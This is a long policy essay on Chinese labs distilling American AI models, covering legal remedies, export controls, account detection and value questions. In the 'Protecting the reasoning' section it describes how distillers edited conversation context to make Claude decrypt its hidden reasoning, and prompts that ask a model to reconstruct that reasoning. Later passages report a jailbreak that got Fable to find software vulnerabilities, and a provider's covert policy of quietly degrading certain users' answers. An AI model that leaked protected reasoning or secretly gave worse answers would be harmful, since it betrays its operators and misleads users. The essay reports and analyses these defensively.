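Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but only against people who get it by improper means. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, points out that a distiller needs only API access and does not have to steal weights or break into servers. Studying a product to learn how it works is generally lawful, and an answer that any customer can buy is hardly a secret. Providers would have a stronger case over hidden reasoning traces, since they try to conceal them and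 distillers have used fake accounts to get them.

A provider that won a lawsuit would still have to collect damages from a company whose staff and assets are mostly in China, where courts have seldom enforced American judgments.

Even parties to a direct contract can disagree about what it allows. The law firm Proskauer describes a dispute in which Fastcase licensed data to a company called Alexi, which used it for a generative AI product. Fastcase ended the licence and sued for breach of contract, misuse of trade secrets and unfair competition. Alexi replied that the agreement was never meant to rule out this use, and in December 2025 it asked the court to restore the earlier arrangement while the case continued. Fastcase knew who had its data and had a contract with that company, but a provider suing over answers collected through proxies might have neither advantage.

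### Detecting coordinated accounts

Providers therefore rely mainly on technical measures. Identity checks on new customers stop some distillers, but others can pass them with stolen identities and payment cards, and proxy services replace banned accounts with new ones. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect.

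Limiting requests per account does not help much either. The Alibaba-linked campaign that Anthropic reported in June averaged only about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily exceed. According to Lawfare, Google has cited a much smaller attack on Gemini, of 100,000 queries.

Comparing accounts with one another works better. In Anthropic's example, a single prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but large numbers of similar prompts suggest that someone is collecting training data. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the September advisory, recommends looking for accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, use far more than their subscriptions would suggest, or process as many requests as a large business.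 An honest start-up could show some of these signs too, for example if it signed up and immediately sent the same prompt thousands of times to sort its customers' emails.

### Protecting the reasoning

Anthropic has put much of its recent effort into protecting Claude's reasoning, which distillers value more than its final answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes Anthropic's test of how much the reasoning helps them. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

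It is hard to tell from these two scores how much protection a summary gives, because the student's score before training is missing. If the student had started at 60%, training on the summaries would have gained it 11.8 of the 20.4 points available from the full reasoning, more than half. If it had started at 70%, the gain would have been 1.8 of 10.4 points, about a sixth.

Hiding the reasoning is complicated because Claude needs it again later in a conversation. Until recently, a distiller could exploit this in three steps:

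1. Claude reasons about a request and answers it. The API returns the answer together with the reasoning in encrypted form, called a thinking block.
2. The user's software sends the whole conversation back with the next message, including the thinking block, so that Claude can pick up where it left off.
3. A distiller edits the part of the conversation before the block, in a way that gets Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it.

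Anthropic's API now returns an error unless each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, a check Anthropic calls "preserved thinking". The check applies to all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For several other models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation from new accounts. On several recent models, a block works only for the account that created it or a linked account, so a banned distiller can't keep using the same blocks from an unlinked account.

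Enforcement also inconveniences honest developers. Many programs shorten the early part of a long conversation or change Claude's tools partway through, and some of these programs need rewriting. A developer can instead drop the affected reasoning blocks, but Claude then continues without that earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens.

Other distillers ask the model for its reasoning. The Next Web describes prompts in which a distiller tells the model to picture how it reached its last answer and write out those steps. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to block such requests, including ones that ask Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside particular tags. It lowers usage limits for accounts that keep sending them. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

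These measures protect Claude's abilities better than its values. A distiller who never sees the reasoning still receives Claude's final answers, including its opinions and refusals. A laboratory can use those answers to train a student model to discuss politics or decline requests much as Claude does.

### Anthropic's figures from October

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports "early evidence" that the company's new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted. The methods block fewer than 0.1% of benign requests, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic measured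 all of these figures itself.

A cut of this size would slow a large campaign but might not end it. If it applied evenly to the 1.6 million exchanges a day that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, between 16,000 and 160,000 a day would still be useful to a distiller. At that rate, a laboratory could collect 800,000 examples, the number DeepSeek used to train the student models it distilled from R1, in 5 to 50 days. These figures concern reasoning, so a distiller that needed only final answers might lose much less.

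Anthropic also can't count data taken by distillers it fails to detect, so a large fall in the amount it detects could partly reflect better disguises. Some distillers may have moved to other companies' models, in which case the fall for Claude would overstate the fall for American models as a whole. 许 reports that Anthropic warned distillers would move if other developers, platforms and hosting companies did not build similar defences.

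Providers may be slow to enforce their terms against distillers, because defences cost money and distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack, and has given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

### Making answers worse in secret

The September advisory also recommends that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training data. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the agencies intend this for requests judged malicious with "high confidence", and that providers would not tell the user about the changes, though they would tell legitimate researchers.

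Secrecy is useful because a distiller who sees a request blocked can reword it until something gets through. The agencies say that Chinese companies automatically switch to another route when one is blocked. A distiller who does not notice that the responses have been altered has no reason to switch, and wastes time and money training on poor data.

But the same companies also use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures, according to the advisory. If a provider put mistakes into a program, a distiller who tested the program would discard it. Errors in legal advice or history are harder to detect automatically, so they would be more likely to reach the student model and then its users, who had no part in the distillation.

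Anthropic had tried hidden limits three months earlier, though not against distillation. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed that the model would, without telling users, give them less effective help with developing frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes the policy, which listed methods such as modifying the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal state and adding a small set of extra weights. Anthropic expected these limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its safeguards against distillation were to remain visible.

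The policy caused an outcry, and within two days of the release Anthropic was changing course, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). The company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Its explanation appears in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said it had chosen invisible limits because it could aim them more narrowly and release the model sooner. Visible safeguards take time to build because they must withstand users probing them for weaknesses. Under the new policy, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests, and the user sees each time this happens. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

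The Next Web similarly objects that, under the agencies' advice, an honest customer who came under suspicion would get worse answers and have no way to know. Even an accurate classifier would flag many honest customers. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests come from distillers, and that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 950 requests from distillers and 999 from honest customers, so more than half of the altered answers would go to honest customers.

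A provider could reduce these errors by acting only against accounts with many flagged requests. This works if the errors are random, since an honest customer who sends 100 requests would receive only 0.1 false flags on average. It works less well for a business whose normal requests resemble distillation, because the classifier would flag that business repeatedly.

A customer who unknowingly receives altered code may put it into a hospital's software, whereas one whose request is visibly blocked can complain, reword it or use another provider. Anthropic's October results also weaken the case for secrecy, because Anthropic attributes the fall to errors, blocks, charges and bans, which customers can see. Secret alteration might be defensible against an account that other evidence has already tied to a distiller, but the provider could simply close that account.

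### Sharing information between competitors

A distiller who spreads requests over several providers shows each one only part of the pattern. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each see 5,000 accounts sending similar prompts, each might mistake the traffic for that of a popular app. The connection between the accounts would be clearer if the providers could see that all 15,000 used the same payment details or internet addresses. The three agencies therefore recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and API resellers compare what they see.

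The companies already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that this exchange remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and courts judge many of these agreements by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. The Just Security article argues that sharing narrow security information, such as signs of a fraudulent account network, would probably pass that test. But company lawyers would have to assess each exchange separately, which slows a response that may be needed within hours.

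The government has resolved this kind of doubt before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress wrote a protection into law the following year. The Law Reform Institute, the article author's organisation, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement about distillation and wants Congress to add a legal safe harbour. The White House's April memorandum promised to share information with companies and help them coordinate, but the commentators at Lawfare were "underwhelmed" by its specific commitments.

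The companies have some reason to be cautious about working together against distillers. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026) covers a lawsuit that accuses leading AI companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. The case does not concern distillation, and exchanging lists of suspicious internet addresses is very different from agreeing on how fast to build new models. Jointly refusing the same customers would be harder to defend than sharing technical signs of distillation, especially if some of those customers turned out to be honest. A start-up wrongly banned by one provider can switch to another unless they all use the same blacklist.

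### The charge of double standards

Critics say that American AI companies built their models from other people's work but object when others learn from those models. Their main example is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Fortune reports that the authors accused Anthropic of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries instead of buying and scanning copies, and that the company paid about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

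A September 2026 commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu argues that AI companies forbid others to learn from their outputs when they are ahead, but call AI training legitimate learning when they need other people's data. It also cites screenshots in which Claude 4.8 called itself Alibaba's Qwen, though such mistakes are weak evidence of distillation. Some Americans share part of the criticism. According to Huxiu, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, called in August for the US government to protect the principle that models can learn from other models.

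Anthropic replies that distillation is widely used and legitimate, and that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models. It objects to competitors who collect Claude's answers covertly, through fraudulent accounts and against its terms. This answers the charge that it condemns a technique it uses itself, but does not fully answer the comparison with books. In both disputes, the strongest complaint is about how a company obtained the text, through pirate libraries in one case and fake accounts in the other. Any wrong Anthropic did to authors would not excuse fraud by DeepSeek. But a company that defends training on published work without permission will find it harder to argue that training on its own answers is wrong in itself, so its better argument is that its customers agreed not to do so.

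The Huxiu commentary also argues that the phrase "distillation attack" merges three different accusations. Training a competing model on Claude's answers is closest to a breach of contract. Opening accounts with stolen cards and credentials is fraud. Secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude deceives those customers and sends their data abroad, whether or not anyone trains on the replies. The commentary contends that Anthropic combined the three to persuade Congress to outlaw training on a model's outputs, and that anyone who replies that distillation is common practice has already accepted treating them as one.

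The distinction is useful because each accusation needs different evidence. Anthropic's account records could establish fraud even if nobody learned how the answers were used, but a claim about training a competing model requires evidence of that use. The victims also differ. If Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, as alleged, those customers had the most reason to complain.

Still, Anthropic had a reason to describe the practices together, since it says fake accounts provided the access, customers supplied realistic prompts, and Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The commentary also criticizes the laboratories, calling the founders of Chinese AI companies politically foolish for sending customers' data through foreign services they did not control. It contrasts them with Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, who reportedly told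 staff in August that ByteDance's AI team would not rely on distillation even if it temporarily fell behind.

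## How export controls and sanctions apply to distillation

A provider can close a distiller's accounts but has little power over a company in China, so American officials have looked to export controls and sanctions. Export controls require a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Sanctions can freeze a foreign party's property and bar Americans from dealing with that party. Export controls cover the chips used to train a student model much better than they cover the teacher model's answers, which the student learns from.

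### What the export rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tightened its controls on advanced AI chips in stages since October 2022, though it has also loosened them at times. Exporters need a licence to supply these chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company operates elsewhere. In January 2026, the agency's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China, which BIS had previously presumed it would refuse.

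Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. BIS did not restrict this until November 2026. Its rule also makes claims about whether earlier rentals were legal, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls those claims contestable.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded it, including the control on weights. Enforcing the control would not have stopped distillation, because a distiller never receives the teacher's weights.

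Access to a model over the internet has traditionally fallen outside export controls. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The firm also points to a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would authorise BIS to regulate remote access. The bill suggests that BIS does not clearly have that power already.

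The text a model returns could in principle count as "technology", which the law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Detailed instructions for making a controlled chip would presumably qualify, even if Claude wrote them, but a worked algebra problem would not. A lawyer might argue that a million of Claude's answers are information needed to develop a new model, but that argument would be hard to sustain now that BIS has removed its entry for model weights.

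| Item | Position in early December 2026 | Use to a distiller |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Licence required for Chinese-owned companies | Training the student |
| Remote use of chips abroad | Licence required for the chips if a data centre supplies Chinese companies above a threshold | Training the student |
| Secret model weights | No specific control | None |
| Access to a model through an API | Not an export, according to older BIS opinions | Collecting answers |
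| Text that a model returns | Outside the rules unless the text itself is controlled technology | Training data |

A laboratory can therefore collect millions of answers without receiving anything that clearly needs a licence. It may break the provider's terms and commit fraud to get an account, but neither is an export violation. The Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence, does not clearly change this, because it too applies only to exports. BIS put Zhipu on the list in January 2025, but if the September advisory is right, Zhipu still took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

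### The June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos

For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department treated access to a model as an export. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, and only a few trusted cybersecurity partners received Mythos. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either one. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

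The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for everyone. It later explained that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

The order was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. BIS has used such letters fairly often for chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

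Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation, section 744.22(b), that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds are open to challenge. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. If BIS was controlling the model itself as "technology", the model had to be technology needed for some other item, and the letter named no such item. The letter also treated API access as a controlled "release", which contradicts the three advisory opinions still on BIS's website at the time.

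Four members of Congress from both parties raised a further objection in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether the department had conducted the interagency review and given the public notice that the 2018 law requires before it identifies an emerging technology, and whether open-weight models had the same capability.

The government issued the order in response to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order withheld from foreigners an ability that a Chinese model already offered them. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted the order lifted.

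Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos to organisations named in an annex. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a third letter, dated 30 June, ended the requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

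No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers, but dropped the case once the controls ended. One of the company's lawyers discusses the dismissal in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The order concerned hacking, but its legal theory could apply to distillation. If API access is an export, a proxy service that resells Claude to a Chinese laboratory might be exporting without a licence, which can be a crime. Prosecutors could then bring a case against proxy operators within their reach. American providers would also face legal risk whenever someone got through with a false identity, and Anthropic's response in June shows how a provider might react. The theory would not clearly cover a laboratory that never uses the model and buys saved conversations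 from an intermediary, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

### The White House memorandum and diplomacy

The administration's policy on distillation dates from 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios signed the memorandum NSTM-4. In it, the administration promises to share information about distillation campaigns with American AI companies, help those companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum imposes no penalties and sets no deadline for introducing them.

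A day later, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security. Other governments matter because some of the proxy services and data centres that Chinese laboratories use are in their countries.

In July, Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). American officials discussed distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month, but evidently settled little, since the American advisory and the Chinese commerce ministry's rejection of it followed in September.

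### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress has considered a law aimed specifically at distillers. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, on 15 April 2026. It would work in stages:

1. Within 180 days, the executive branch would identify the foreign parties that have extracted capabilities from American models, and the operators of the fraudulent account networks that helped them.
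2. It would publish their names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", report to Congress, and update its findings every year for three years.
3. A committee of government departments would decide by majority vote whether to add each party, and certain affiliates in which it owns a majority, to the Entity List.
4. The president could also freeze the party's property and block its transactions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main American sanctions law, but would not have to.

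The bill protects only closed-source models that Americans own. In the text published by the U.S. Congress, an "entity of concern" includes companies based in or controlled from a "country of concern", as well as any foreign party that attempts an extraction attack. A French or Japanese distiller could therefore be listed too.

The assessment may be the most useful part of the bill because it would require the government to state what role distillation plays in each laboratory's development. The public debate has relied mostly on disclosures by the companies whose models the laboratories distilled, as Just Security points out. The assessment could fill this gap, the largest in the evidence, although much of the support for its findings would probably stay classified.

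An article in Just Security defends leaving the sanctions optional, because a president could then offer to delay or withdraw a penalty if a laboratory stops distilling. The drawback is that a president may never use the power, and the article concedes that past American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property have often disappointed.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 in April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In June, Huizenga submitted an amendment with the same definitions to the House Rules Committee. The annual defence bill was another possible route. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two. As of early December, H.R. 8283 does not appear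 to have become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

Members of Congress have also proposed a milder measure. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes an October bill that would have NIST, the federal standards institute, help companies defend against such attacks. One of the bill's sponsors argued that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

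### The November rule on overseas computing

The strictest measure so far applies to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also covers other countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

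The rule attaches the condition to the chips, so BIS does not have to decide whether remote access is an export. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to Alibaba on a large scale, the change of use can require a licence. BIS cannot easily do the same for Claude. When Anthropic runs the model on servers in the United States, no chip or weight leaves the country, so BIS could attach a condition only to the access or the text.

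The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", counted across a data centre or a group of linked ones. A chip's rating is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its rating is

$$989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$$

and the threshold corresponds to about 760 such chips.

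Data centres that already supply more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. The rule also adds a general licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American-owned companies.

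### Whether distillation undermines chip controls

Supporters of H.R. 8283 argue that distillation lets China get round the chip controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, says Chinese companies distil closed American models "instead of training [their] own". Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) similarly describes distillation as the latest way round the controls, after stockpiling, smuggling and offshore data centres. It cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%.

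Anthropic instead argues from the same campaigns that distillation makes chip controls more necessary, because a laboratory needs advanced chips to use extraction on a large scale.

A rough calculation shows what each side gets right. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token of text. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 800,000 answers, the number DeepSeek used for its R1 students, and that each answer averages 5,000 tokens. One pass through these 4 billion tokens takes

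$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed would need about 1,200 hours, so 760 of them would finish in about an hour and a half. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3, would keep those 760 chips busy for about eight months.

Chip controls therefore hardly affect the fine-tuning itself. But a distiller still needs a strong base model, which somebody has to pretrain, and usually runs a lot of reinforcement learning afterwards. Distillation can also save computing not counted in these figures. The American company has already done the lengthy training that made the teacher model able to reason, and it runs the teacher on its own chips each time a distiller sends a request.

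Reuters reported on 26 November that Chinese laboratories were having problems both with losing access to overseas data centres and with stronger defences against distillation, in a story carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests that distillation is important to the laboratories but does not fully replace chips. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but did not. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Zhipu still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the person said the new chip rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost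 all its overseas computing.

The report fits the view that a leading laboratory needs both answers from American models and American chips, which gives some support to each side. The evidence is thin, though, because it relies on unnamed people, and Zhipu's staff might prefer to blame Washington for a delay with other causes. GLM-5.5 is also very large, with about 3 trillion weights, so technical problems could easily have delayed it. The chip rule had been in force for only a week, so its effects were still forecasts. Moonshot's estimate also assumes a complete cut-off, although BIS may grant some licences.

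Chinese laboratories can also adapt. Three days before the report, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and said a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion weights. If so, a shortage of chips and of answers from foreign models may make Chinese models more efficient as well as delay them.

### What penalties cannot undo

Anyone who has already downloaded Kimi or DeepSeek can keep using it whatever happens to the company that made it, so putting Moonshot on the Entity List would not remove existing copies of Kimi. A penalty can reduce what a laboratory gains from its next distillation campaign, but it cannot reduce the capabilities of models the laboratory has already released.

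Those capabilities also spread between laboratories. Taiwan's Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology argues, in research cited by Just Security, that a few Chinese laboratories extract capabilities and others then adopt them through published techniques and open-weight releases. A company that trains on Kimi's answers may benefit from Claude without contacting Anthropic. H.R. 8283 would be hard to apply to that company, because Kimi is not a closed-source American model.

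Listed companies can also restructure by creating new, unrestricted subsidiaries. The risk analysis firm Kharon has documented Chinese technology companies doing this within weeks of a listing. BIS had a rule that automatically extended restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

Just Security proposes that the government escalate gradually. BIS would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, which requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that they threaten American interests. A new sanctions programme could then bar American cloud companies from supplying them with computing power for training, and target executives and proxy operators. The government would impose full blocking sanctions only if the laboratories kept distilling. Prosecutors could also bring criminal charges,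 perhaps for unauthorised access to computers, but they could rarely get a defendant from China into court.

The later stages would hurt American companies too. A joint House report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on 20 November finds that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. It attributes their popularity to low cost, easy customisation and near-leading performance, and says the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at that price. Full sanctions on Moonshot could stop an American company from paying for a Kimi licence or for hosting by Moonshot. It is less clear whether a company could keep using weights it had downloaded for free. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi under a commercial partnership, so it might have to replace the base of its main product.

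The House report still recommends penalizing illicit extraction and building an American alternative. It also finds that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, which suggests that a laboratory cut off from Claude would have other American sources of training data.

China has promised countermeasures. It could do little to Anthropic or OpenAI directly, because they sell so little there. Just Security considers restrictions on critical minerals the more consequential option. China has imposed them before, and the United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Sanctions over distillation could therefore hurt American manufacturers.

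### Capability and values

None of these measures depends on the content of the resulting model's answers. H.R. 8283 would treat a laboratory that copied Claude's answers about Taiwan unchanged the same as one that rewrote them to follow the Chinese government's position. A company that downloaded Llama and trained it to give that position would fall outside the bill, because it would have extracted nothing from a closed model. The November rule likewise depends on processing power and who owns the customer.

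American officials mention values when they explain their policies. NSTM-4 has a sentence about ideological neutrality, and BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of letting China train advanced models. But the measures can affect values only indirectly. If Chinese models fall behind, fewer people abroad may use them and be exposed to their political slant.

The House report comes closer to the problem when it warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Its recommendations under "Know What Is Running" could help American organisations find out which Chinese models they depend on, but would not change how those models answer.

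Stopping distillation might bring Chinese models' political views closer to those common in China. If Zhipu lost access to Claude's answers and trained on its own models' answers instead, the next GLM would learn from fewer American opinions. The effect is probably small while laboratories mainly collect code and mathematics, but it would be larger for those that train on their customers' everyday conversations with Claude.

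## What a state can still claim over a model's values

A government that speaks of AI sovereignty may be making any of four claims: that it has authority over AI services on its territory, that it owns the values its companies train into their models, that foreigners are obliged to leave those values in place, or that a model made at home carries the country's own values. The table shows how well each claim holds up when someone distils a model across a border.

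| Claim | A foreign company distils the country's models abroad | A domestic company distils a foreign model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over services on its territory | Applies only if someone offers the student in the country | Applies in full |
| Ownership of a model's values | No clear legal basis | No clear legal basis |
| A right that foreigners leave the values in place | Only what a contract or licence provides | The teacher's country could make the claim, on the same weak basis |
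| A home-made model carries home values | Not relevant | Uncertain until someone tests the answers |

### Authority over services

A state keeps almost all of its authority over services because that authority does not depend on where a model came from. China can hold any public chatbot on the mainland to its rules, and American agencies can refuse to buy a model they consider biased. Neither government can do much about a service abroad. Beijing, for example, could keep R1 1776 off the mainland market but could not stop Perplexity from offering it in the United States.

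Liu and colleagues point out that information control used to stop at the border, because a regulator could compel a domestic company but the restriction did not travel with the technology. Filters around a service still work this way, but a constraint in a model's weights goes with every copy, even to countries where the state behind it has no authority. Someone in Osaka may therefore run into a rule made in Beijing, but Chinese officials have no power there to stop a Japanese developer from training the constraint away.

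### Ownership of values

It is unclear what a state would own. Copyright protects particular wording, not opinions, so nobody can own the view that Taiwan is part of China. Any rights in a model's weights would normally belong to the company that trained it, not to the government whose rules the company followed. A model's values also come from many sources, including web text from around the world and, in a distilled model, the teacher's answers.

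Ownership would not fit Washington's complaint anyway. An owner objects when someone takes its property, but part of the complaint in NSTM-4, the White House memorandum of April 2026, is that distillers leave American values behind. In the passage quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, Michael Kratsios writes that distillation lets foreign actors strip out security protocols and "undo mechanisms that ensure those AI models are ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". That complaint holds only if foreigners ought to keep those mechanisms. Yet two American companies, Perplexity and Microsoft, openly retrained the Chinese model R1 to answer questions that China censors.

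### Whether the American and Chinese cases differ

The best argument for distinguishing Perplexity's alteration of R1 from the Chinese laboratories' alleged training on Claude's answers is that Perplexity had the developer's permission. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model if they keep the copyright and licence notice. DeepSeek wrote in its release note, quoted in the forum thread *DeepSeek-R1*, that this was "for clear open access". Anthropic's terms, by contrast, forbid training competing models on Claude's answers, and the Chinese laboratories allegedly used false identities to get them.

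The Chinese government did not sign that licence, but it has encouraged such releases. In *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, presents Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights as a national achievement. It would be awkward for Beijing to celebrate this and then object when foreigners change the weights. Companies can still attach conditions to later models. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) report in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that a business earning over $20 million a year from hosting models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to offer Kimi K3.

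Kratsios does not accept that a licence settles the matter. According to The Decoder, the memorandum states that there is "nothing open about supposedly open models" that come from malicious exploitation. A company can license only the rights it has, but American providers may not own their models' answers. The argument would also hurt American companies. The US agencies say DeepSeek trained R1 on distilled data. If that undermines the licence, Perplexity and Microsoft had no clear permission to change R1.

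The purpose of a constraint matters as well. Someone can consistently condemn the removal of safeguards and welcome the removal of censorship. Refusing to help make a nerve agent protects people everywhere, including those who never use the model, whereas refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre protects a government from criticism, and removing that refusal endangers no bystander.

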